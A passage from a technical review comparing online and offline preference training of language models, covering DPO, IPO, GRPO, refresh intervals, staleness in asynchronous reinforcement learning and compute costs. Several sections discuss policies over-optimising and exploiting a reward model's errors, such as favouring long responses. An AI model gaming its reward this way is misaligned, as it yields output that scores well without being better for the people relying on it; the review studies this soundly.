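Online training depends on coverage too. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models answer from a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in pre-training. DPO brought five models from three families nearly to the maximum score. GRPO barely changed this behaviour, even though it raised the question-answering score used as its reward. The starting models seldom gave the text's answer during GRPO training, so GRPO had little to reinforce, whereas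 DPO's pairs included examples of that answer from the beginning.

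## Google DeepMind's test of why fresh samples help

In the Tsinghua experiments, online training usually did better than offline training, although there is a reason to expect that it wouldn't. A reward model and a DPO policy can learn from the same fixed set of human comparisons. Reinforcement learning with that reward model then produces far more text, but no person judges any of it. The reward model can add no information beyond what was in the original comparisons, and it may lose some.

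In most reinforcement learning, it is clear why fresh samples help. A program that plays a game learns the true score of every game it plays, so each one gives it new information. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, looked for an explanation that would hold for language models. They used the same loss for the online and offline runs and changed only the source of the responses.

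### One loss, two sources of responses

The loss was IPO (identity preference optimisation), a close relative of DPO:

loss = ( log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

The first two terms make up the same gap that DPO trains the policy to widen. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas IPO sets a target of 1/(2β) for the gap and penalises the policy for overshooting it. With β at 0.1, the value in most of the runs, the target is 5. At that target, the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one about 148 times as strongly as the reference model does.

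Tang and colleagues replaced human judges with a model so that every comparison had a known right answer. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model from Google's T5 family on human comparisons, used it to relabel every pair in the datasets, and treated its judgements as the truth. They called it the golden preference model. A preference model compares two responses and estimates which is better, while a reward model scores one response at a time. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first trained a preference model of that size on the same pairs, then used it to pick the winner between two responses that the current policy had just generated.

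The pairs came from four public datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. A policy's score was its win rate against a fixed opponent, as judged by the golden model. The opponent was a policy trained online with the golden model.

A policy can gain or lose quality by moving further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the fine-tuned starting model. They searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs, but used a single setting, already tuned on summarisation, for the online runs. They did not adjust for the extra compute that the online runs used.

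On all four datasets, the win rates of both online and offline policies rose with KL divergence and then fell. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher. The gap between the best win rates was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets. The online policies' win rate fell partly because the small preference model became less accurate as the policies moved away from the pairs used to train that model.

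### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The offline decline is harder to explain, because an offline run has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this decline for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third pairwise loss. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

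With all three losses, performance rose and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, the 6.9B policies typically peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then kept getting worse. The 1B model began to decline almost immediately. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did, and at 6.9B it showed little or no decline.

The win rates fitted a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for reinforcement learning in 2023:

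R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. Quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1, then falls as the model moves further from the reference model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the position of the peak must also depend on the number of comparisons used to estimate the reward.

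A DPO policy over-optimises its own implicit reward, which can be inaccurate for responses unlike those in the data. The policy then gives too much probability to any response whose implicit reward is too high.

Length is one example. Preference datasets tend to favour long answers, and Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in the 1B model than in the larger ones. Correcting for length changed the curves, but they still rose and then fell.

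A developer couldn't have spotted the decline from DPO's training statistics, because neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common among direct methods, and reports that a version that relaxes the KL penalty adaptively reached a higher peak than DPO.

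### Coverage, quality and the order of the data

Online and offline training both over-optimise, but the online runs reached higher quality at the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues tested five possible reasons for this difference.

The most obvious explanation was coverage. A policy's responses change as it trains, so an online run may see a wider range of text than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, along with the small preference model's labels, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Without the shuffling, the new run would have repeated the online run step for step. When they checked this, the training statistics agreed to within about 0.1%, with the discrepancy growing slowly. Shuffling therefore kept all the content and removed only the match between each pair and the policy's state at that point in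 training.

That match mattered, since offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta later measured how long the delay can be before results get worse.

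Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training did worse because the responses in the fixed datasets were too poor. They used the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, to write both responses in every pair, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the starting model.

This result is awkward for the theory behind IPO. Suppose a policy μ wrote the training data and could have written any response. The loss is then lowest at

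π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y beats μ) / β )

which is the starting model reweighted towards responses that beat μ. The formula doesn't guarantee a policy better than μ, because the KL penalty may hold it back. But with β at 0.1 the reweighting is strong, and the policy should clearly improve on the starting model. Tang and colleagues suspect the assumption that μ could have written anything. A highly trained policy writes a narrow range of text, and pairs from that range carry little information about the responses the starting model tends to give.

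Further datasets supported this. Offline training did well when one response in each pair came from the starting model and the other from an online policy after 800 steps. It did worse when one came from the 800-step policy and the other from an online policy after 4,000 steps, even though the two responses still differed considerably in quality. The original pairs also worked well. They were close to the starting model's own writing because it had been fine-tuned on all the chosen and rejected responses. Offline data therefore seem to work best when the starting model might have written at least one response in each pair. In a later study, however, on-policy data helped Llama-3 but hurt another model, Zephyr.

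### Better classifiers, worse writers

A policy trained on preference pairs is also a classifier, since its implicit reward ranks any two responses. Offline policies may have done worse because they classified less accurately than preference models. They reached about 70% accuracy at best on the training pairs, against 70% to 90% for preference models of the same size.

But a policy's accuracy did not predict how well it wrote. Online policies ranked slightly less than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, yet they won more often than the offline policies. The more accurate offline checkpoints did not write noticeably better responses. None of the policies, online or offline, could rank its own responses significantly better than chance, which an optimal policy should do easily.

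Likelihood displacement helps explain this. During offline training, the chosen responses became less likely and the rejected ones even more so, which improves the ranking without necessarily improving what the policy writes. The dataset's chosen responses also became less likely under the online policies, but by a smaller amount. Online training updated each policy on its own current responses, so it shifted probability more directly towards better ones.

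If the pairwise loss causes this behaviour, a simpler loss might close the gap. Tang and colleagues tried one that raises the probability of the winner in each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, with little difference on the third, Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

The order of the data therefore mattered for the pairwise loss but made little difference when the model was trained to imitate the preferred responses. A plausible reason is that imitating a good response helps throughout training, while lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer gives achieves little. If so, part of the benefit of fresh samples depends on which loss is used.

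The last possible explanation was model size, so Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the small preference model. The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly as the policies grew. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank much faster. In larger models, coverage may therefore explain more of the difference, and the order of the data less. Today's models are far larger than any in these experiments, so the result on shuffling may not apply to them. It is also unclear how PPO would have done, because every run used a simpler loss.

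### Coverage theory

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalise the coverage argument. They assume the training pairs come from the reference model, and measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant C for every policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

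Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. DPO then falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to C√ε, where C is the global constant. Reinforcement learning has the same guarantee, but with C replaced by the local constant, which is never larger than C and may be much smaller.

Without global coverage, DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is almost exact on the data. Suppose the reference model gives only responses 1 and 2, β is 0.1, and the implicit reward of each response is 0.01 too low. The policy then gives each response about 10% less probability than it should, since e^(−0.01/0.1) is about 0.90. The missing probability can all go to response 3, which the reference model never gives, and the KL divergence is then infinite. The error in this example is far smaller than in the Tsinghua counterexample, but the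 example also relies on a probability of exactly zero.

Real language models give every text a non-zero probability, so global coverage holds, but with an enormous constant C. If the reference model gives some fifty-token text a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, C must be at least 10¹⁰⁰, because coverage has to hold for every possible policy, including one that always produces that text. The local constant can also be exponentially large. The bounds give a reason to expect reinforcement learning to be safer, but they don't show how much safer.

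The guarantee for reinforcement learning also requires the reward model's scores to stay within a fixed range, which developers usually ensure by clipping or rescaling them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can fail on the same example if the scores are unbounded.

They used the theory to design a hybrid method, HyPO. It trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the current policy. No person or reward model judges those responses. The table shows results for Pythia models on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge.

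| | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.4B | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| HyPO, 1.4B | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| DPO, 2.8B | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| HyPO, 2.8B | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fresh text can therefore help DPO without new judgements of quality, because it lets the trainer measure and limit the policy's drift. HyPO still had lower win rates than published results for PPO. Better control of drift also cannot explain the whole advantage of online training, since Tang and colleagues found a performance gap between online and offline policies at the same KL divergence.

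### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, think coverage is only part of the answer. They prove that under idealised conditions online and offline training reach the same policy, however poorly the data cover the possible responses. The main conditions are that optimisation is perfect and that the reward model and policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards.

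The researchers then made the online and offline conditions as similar as they could in practice, and online training still did better. The task was again summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models, and both runs used the DPO loss with the same settings. In the online run, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed the new pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline policy's, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human comparisons.

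Their explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than writing. Checking a path through a maze, for example, only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model only has to judge a response, while a DPO policy has to anticipate the reward at every token. On this view, training a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal under some fairly simple reward model.

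Two observations support this for summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy. A reward model also ranked unseen pairs more accurately than a DPO policy trained from the same checkpoint on the same data.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the online advantage would disappear when judging was no easier than writing. When they shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, an online round gained only about one percentage point over offline DPO. The online round gained nothing when they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human-written summary. To judge well, a model would need to know that summary, and could then write it out.

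Other explanations also fit these results. With two-word summaries, the policy can't drift far from its data, so coverage should matter less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model was not given the human-written summaries when it scored the candidates, so it probably learned a poor reward, and online training with a poor reward shouldn't help.

Another experiment showed that the source of the responses also mattered. The original pairs came from a mixture of models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written by the starting model, an online round that sampled from that model did no better than offline DPO, since both now trained on responses from the same source. An online round that sampled new responses from the finished DPO policy still improved results.

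Shi and colleagues compared the methods when the policy, the reward model or both are too limited. When both are too limited but can still represent the same rewards, reinforcement learning and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both by learning from the current policy's responses. If their limits differ, either method can do better. Fresh samples can therefore help even when a separate reward model has no advantage, but they can't make up for the policy's limits when only the policy is too limited.

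Their formulas also show how much more data DPO may need when the true reward is simple. If the reward depends on only k of the d features that describe a response, a reward model's squared error after n comparisons can shrink in proportion to k log d / n. DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d / n, because the value of an unfinished response may depend on all the features. If 50 out of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, so a reward model might need a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

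The proof is less helpful in practice, because this rate requires an estimator that is hard to compute. The efficient alternative has an error bound proportional to the square root of k log d / n. That bound is looser than DPO's for the large datasets on which Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can't beat d / n. Their experiments, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons, still agree with the general prediction. Reward models based on GPT-2 Large ranked pairs better than DPO when data were scarce.

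### How much credit belongs to the preference model?

If judging is easier to learn, an offline method could use a separate judge without generating new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) propose such a method, DP3O, in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They argue that earlier work credited fresh data with gains that came partly from the preference model used to label the data.

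DP3O trains a preference model on the original pairs and then uses its probabilities to soften the labels on those same pairs. DPO treats the chosen response as a certain winner. DP3O instead sets the target probability to

α + (1 − α) · p

where p is the preference model's estimate that the chosen response is better, and α is the weight on the original label. If p is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The loss is then lowest at a finite implicit reward gap, about 1.7.

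Zhang and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B with 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They ran iterative DPO for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight new responses per prompt. Each win rate below is the average of the win rates against the starting model's responses and against the dataset's chosen responses.

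| | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO but 68% more than plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but it closed only half of the gap between plain and iterative DPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 82.7%, close to iterative DPO's 84.3%. Against the dataset's chosen responses, its win rate was 53.2%, well below iterative DPO's 61.1%.

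An appendix separates the two effects better than the main comparison does. It adds an iterative version of DP3O and a version of iterative DPO in which the policy's implicit reward labels the new responses.

| Average win rate | No separate preference model | Soft labels from a preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| New pairs over three rounds | 66.8% | 74.3% |

New pairs added 3.5 points without the preference model and 6.3 with it. The preference model added 4.7 points on fixed pairs and 7.5 on new ones. Each therefore helped more when combined with the other. These figures come from one small model, but the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues also suggests that a separate preference model isn't enough. A preference model labelled their shuffled pairs, yet offline training on those pairs still did worse than online training on most datasets.

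A preference model may help partly because it memorises labelling mistakes more slowly. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO fitted them almost perfectly on Pythia-1.4B, while a preference model trained from the same checkpoint did no better than chance. They attribute the difference to the size of the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the preference model and 103 million in the policy. But both models could also adjust the much larger network beneath that layer, so the preference model may have needed more than three passes through the data to fit the random labels too.

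Relying on a preference model becomes a weakness when the model is inaccurate enough. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O had an average win rate of 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and plain DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, the labels were close to random, and DP3O fell to 39.9% and DPO to 37.6%. Iterative DPO dropped to 19.3% after its first round and 11.3% after its third, because each round trained the policy on new responses that the faulty preference model had selected.

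## Meta's experiments on how often a model must generate new responses

In the Google DeepMind experiments, slightly shuffling an online run's data did no harm, so responses can be slightly out of date and still be useful. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta measured how far out of date they can be by varying the refresh interval s from 1 (online training) to infinity (offline training). This interval is the number of updates before the generating model receives the newly trained weights.

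A longer interval can save time because generation can run in parallel. With 64 prompts per update and s = 100, the generating model can answer 6,400 prompts at once, since none of the answers depends on an update made in the meantime. With s = 1, the generating model and the trainer must take turns after each batch.

### Results on maths and chat

The single-task runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation. The maths problems came from the public NuminaMath collection, and a program compared each final answer with the reference answer. The researchers removed proofs, which are hard to check this way, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

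The table gives average accuracy over 50 attempts at each problem.

| | Math500 | NuminaMath test problems | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and a little under half on the NuminaMath test problems. Refreshing the generating model every 100 updates was enough to achieve the full improvement. The last four rows differ by about as much as their standard errors, so refreshing the model at every update brought no measurable further gain.

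GRPO did no better than online DPO, so the policy-gradient loss does not explain online training's advantage over offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, and then adding GRPO's loss to that, but neither version clearly beat DPO with a single random pair.

For the chat task, Meta's researchers took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, scored the responses. Training ran for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so each prompt came up about 48 times. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, with a correction for response length, and on Arena-Hard.

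The headings in the published table of chat results wrongly group the four columns by benchmark. The first two columns actually hold GPT-4-1106's scores on both benchmarks, and the last two hold GPT-4o's. Another table in the same paper repeats some of the GPT-4o scores under the correct names, which confirms this. The results below use corrected headings.

| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
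|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The error hardly affects the main result. The paper reports an average relative improvement of online DPO over offline DPO of 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard, and the corrected figures are about 57.8% and 44.4%. The error matters more for the smaller differences. Both judges scored GRPO below online DPO on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard GPT-4-1106 scored it five points lower and GPT-4o scored it four points higher. The judges' Arena-Hard scores also suggest different conclusions about whether s = 10 was too long an interval. GPT-4-1106 scored it almost the same as online DPO, while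 GPT-4o scored it seven points lower.

### Did refreshing the responses cause the whole gain?

The maths runs differed in their reference model as well as their refresh interval. Semi-online and online DPO updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the generating model, while offline DPO kept the original throughout. Updating the reference model during training had already helped PPO on code in the Tsinghua experiments, so it may also account for some of the gain on maths.

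The chat runs are better controlled than the maths runs. All of them kept the reference model fixed, and the offline, semi-online and online versions of DPO shared the same learning rate and β. Even so, the gap between offline and online training was larger than on maths. The comparison between DPO and GRPO is less controlled on both tasks, because GRPO used a much weaker KL penalty. It shows that two reasonable recipes performed similarly, but not that the losses are equivalent.

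Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, question whether fresh responses are necessary. They changed existing losses in two ways, updating the reference model every few steps and clipping each token's probability ratio before it entered the loss. With the ordinary losses, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions on online data gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training it on offline data. The modified losses closed this gap with the same offline data, and training ran up to six times faster. On maths, a model trained with their version of GRPO could generate new responses up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

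The result holds only for offline data to which the initial reference model gives high probability. Meta's offline maths data probably met this condition, since the starting model wrote them. Offline DPO might therefore have done better on these data with a moving reference model and clipping. Liu and colleagues explain their result through prospect theory, a model of how people misjudge probabilities when they gamble. They assume that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's responses in the same way, but the moving reference model and clipping could work for other reasons, such as keeping updates small.

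### How training failed

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. They made it more stable by changing epsilon, a small number used by the Adam optimiser. Adam divides the average gradient for each weight by the gradient's recent typical size plus epsilon. This keeps step sizes similar whether gradients are large or small, so even a nearly zero gradient, which may be mostly noise, can cause a full-sized step.

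If a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁶, Adam moves the weight by 99% of the learning rate when epsilon is 10⁻⁸, but by only about 1% when epsilon is 10⁻⁴, the value used in the maths runs. The larger epsilon slows convergence, which a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can offset. The chat runs kept epsilon at 10⁻⁸, and with those settings s = 100 was too unstable to use. The small set of prompts may have contributed to the instability, because 100 updates cover all 1,000 prompts about three times.

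Models trained on maths with online DPO could also collapse into giving very short responses. Early in training, shorter responses were more likely to be correct, so the chosen responses tended to be short. If the reference model stayed fixed, the policy's responses could become too short, and its accuracy fell as well. Faster training increased the risk. When the reference model was updated along with the policy, training stayed stable and responses gradually grew longer.

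Entropy collapse was a less visible problem. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. In maths training, it fell sharply with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, even while response length stayed steady. A policy with low entropy gives much the same answer every time, which leaves little variety for later training to learn from. Adding a reward for higher entropy did not reliably prevent the fall. Offline DPO showed no collapse, but its entropy was measured on responses from the starting model, so the measurement could have missed a collapse.

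On chat tasks, the responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores and the policy learned to produce them. Lanchantin and colleagues left the reward unchanged and corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. AlpacaEval also corrects for length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain, although its judges may reward other features that the reward model also rewards.

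Online DPO on the chat prompts alone also lowered the model's accuracy on Math500, from 47.4% to 35.0%. When the researchers mixed chat and maths prompts in each batch, the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, about as good as training on each task separately. All the experiments used versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the safe refresh interval could differ for other models.

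### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Lanchantin and colleagues tested longer intervals only with DPO and gave no timings. Work on asynchronous reinforcement learning tests them with other methods and reports timings. In an asynchronous system, some GPUs generate responses while others train on earlier ones, so neither group has to wait for the other. The drawback is staleness, meaning that the policy has changed by the time the trainer uses a response.

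In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) first measured how much staleness different losses tolerate. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, generating N batches at a time and then making one update on each. PPO did best when N was 1, did almost as well at 2, and got worse as N grew. Online DPO tolerated staleness much better and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64, when the policy generated responses only four times in the whole run.

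Online DPO used two responses per prompt and PPO used one, which might have explained the difference. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model on the better of two responses, and this method also performed worse with stale data. DPO's pairwise loss is therefore the more likely reason. PPO's update relies on the responses coming from something close to the current policy, and clipping discards more of the training signal as the current policy moves away from the one that generated them. DPO's loss does not require the two to be close. Larger policies were also less affected by stale data, but larger reward models made no difference.

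Noukhovitch and colleagues then built an asynchronous system that trained on responses one update old. On a chat task with Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the synchronous version's win rate of 57.2% in 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model trained asynchronously reached 52.6% accuracy in 129 minutes, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes for synchronous training. They concede that a well-optimised synchronous system would probably outperform their setup, so the time saved may be smaller in practice.

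GRPO is more fragile, at least in its basic form. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, with refresh intervals of 8, 16 and 32. They found that the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the interval. Training at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ was stable with an interval of 8 but collapsed with an interval of 16, where 10⁻⁷ was stable. With an interval of 32, training collapsed at 10⁻⁷, though the 3-billion-parameter model was stable at 8 × 10⁻⁸.

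Lowering the learning rate by too little only postponed the collapse. Among the unstable runs, halving the rate doubled the number of updates before the reward fell, from 32 updates at 10⁻⁶ to 64 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Some runs improved at first and then lost all their gains, so a rising reward doesn't show that the settings are safe.

Semi-online DPO was still stable at s = 100 in Meta's maths runs, which used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Song and colleagues saw GRPO collapse at that learning rate at every interval they tried. This agrees with the finding that DPO tolerates staleness better, but the two studies used different models, and the large epsilon in Meta's runs made many of the steps smaller.

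Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, extended the interval to 1,024 updates. Ordinary GRPO did not collapse, but its average accuracy on five models was 4 to 9 points lower than with a refresh every four updates. The safe interval depends on more than the loss function. The usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 kept training stable by discarding much of the signal from stale responses. When the limits were widened to 0 and 5, the policy learned faster at first but then collapsed.

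The researchers traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. Many updates on responses from the same outdated copy of the policy can make a token in a bad response extremely unlikely, for example less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the model generated it. The current policy would then almost never reach the rest of that response. But GRPO uses each later token's own probability ratio, which doesn't reflect how unlikely the preceding text has become, so it keeps making large updates to the later tokens. Masking the text after the very unlikely tokens prevented collapse, but masking only those tokens did not.

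Tian and colleagues therefore skip a bad response once it contains such a token, and keep the wider clipping limits. With this change and an interval of 1,024, GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO's accuracy on four of the five models and ran 1.53 times as fast on average. Training time fell most for Qwen3-8B-Base, from 58.2 hours to 25.9, but this was also the model that lost accuracy, dropping from 50.3% to 48.2%.

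The table compares these results with those for online DPO. Tian and colleagues' baseline is ordinary GRPO with a maximum lag, or refresh interval, of four updates.

| | Staleness allowed, in updates | Reduction in training time | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1 | 38% | 57.2% → 57.2% |
| Online DPO, Rho-1B, GSM8K | 1 | 41% | 52.2% → 52.6% |
| Modified GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, asynchronous | About 1,000 | 22% | 47.9% → 47.7% |
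| Modified GRPO, Qwen3-8B-Base, generation and training in turn | About 1,000 | 55% | 50.3% → 48.2% |

Refreshing the generating model occasionally was still useful. Over 4,096 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% when the generating model was refreshed every 1,024 updates, 46.1% when it was refreshed every 2,048, and 45.7% with offline reinforcement learning, where the starting model generated every response. The offline run was only 2.3 points behind the best interval. Tian and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, which may hide some deterioration late in training.

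Other methods also make GRPO more tolerant of stale data. *GAC* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks with a staleness of 16, against 53.8% with synchronous training. At a staleness of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed while GAC remained stable. M2PO, an earlier correction for stale data, did badly in these experiments, although it nearly matched or beat ordinary GRPO on most of Tian and colleagues' models at a staleness of 1,024. Results for a correction in one training system may therefore not carry over to another.

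Asynchronous systems usually limit staleness directly. *DORA* (2026) expresses this limit as a maximum, K, on the number of policy versions between generating a response and training on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that responses also become more stale while they wait in the queue after generation. A system that filters out the stalest responses reached its best score in 2 hours 54 minutes, sooner than either synchronous or unfiltered asynchronous training. Another approach is to use a loss that can learn from old responses. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) does this and reports speed-ups of four times or more on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

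### A case where online DPO did worse

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found no benefit from generating new responses during training. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on its own responses, scored by an external reward model trained only on English preferences. On seven Danish benchmarks, offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points after 200 updates and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more during training.

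They attribute this to a feedback loop in online training, in which the policy generates responses, learns which ones the reward model overrates, and produces more of them. In offline training, the reward model only scores a fixed set of responses, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit that model's mistakes. The part of this explanation about online training is sound. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) likewise concludes that online DPO inherits the biases of the reward model that labels its pairs, just as conventional reinforcement learning does.

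But Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the policy was exploiting the reward model, and their results don't look like over-optimisation. Over-optimisation normally makes quality rise and then fall, but quality in the online run barely changed. Meta's chat runs also used an external reward model, and online DPO did far better than offline DPO in them, so using one can't be enough to make online DPO fail.

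The difference in benchmarks may explain much of the disagreement. The Meta judges rated open-ended chat, which the reward model had been trained to score. The Danish benchmarks test areas such as reading comprehension, idioms and civic knowledge. A model can earn higher scores from a reward model without getting better in those areas, and in the Meta experiments online training on chat made the model much worse at maths.

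The online run also generated only 16 responses per prompt, whereas the main offline experiments used 64. If rewards roughly follow a bell curve, the best of 64 responses is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8, so its chosen responses were probably weaker. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. They tested online training in one language on one model, and trained small added sets of weights instead of the full network.

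## What DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning cost in Ai2's open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, is one of the few developers that publish what each stage of post-training costs. It runs DPO and then on-policy reinforcement learning on the same models, and releases the data, code and intermediate models.

In 2024, Ai2 trained Tülu 3, a set of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, keeps the same three stages (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). It comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with two versions. Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The reinforcement learning stage uses a version of GRPO with no KL penalty, so it needs no reference model. Programs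 check the answers to maths, coding and instruction-following prompts, and another language model grades the chat responses.

### Counting the operations

Running a language model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because computing the gradients adds about 4N. These estimates leave out attention to earlier tokens, which takes more computation as responses get longer.

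Suppose every response has T tokens. For one DPO pair, the policy trains on two responses (12NT) and the reference model processes both (4NT), for a total of 16NT. In a GRPO group of eight, each response takes 2NT to generate, 2NT to score with a reward model of equal size, 2NT to run through the reference model and 6NT to train on. That makes 12NT per response and 96NT for the group, six times the compute for the DPO pair.

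The comparison understates the compute DPO needs because it leaves out making the preference pair. The table adds that compute, assuming that the models that write and score the responses are the same size as the policy.

| For one prompt | Operations |
|---|---|
| DPO on an existing pair, with stored reference probabilities | 12NT |
| DPO on an existing pair | 16NT |
| DPO after writing and scoring two responses | 24NT |
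| DPO after writing and scoring eight, keeping the best and worst | 48NT |
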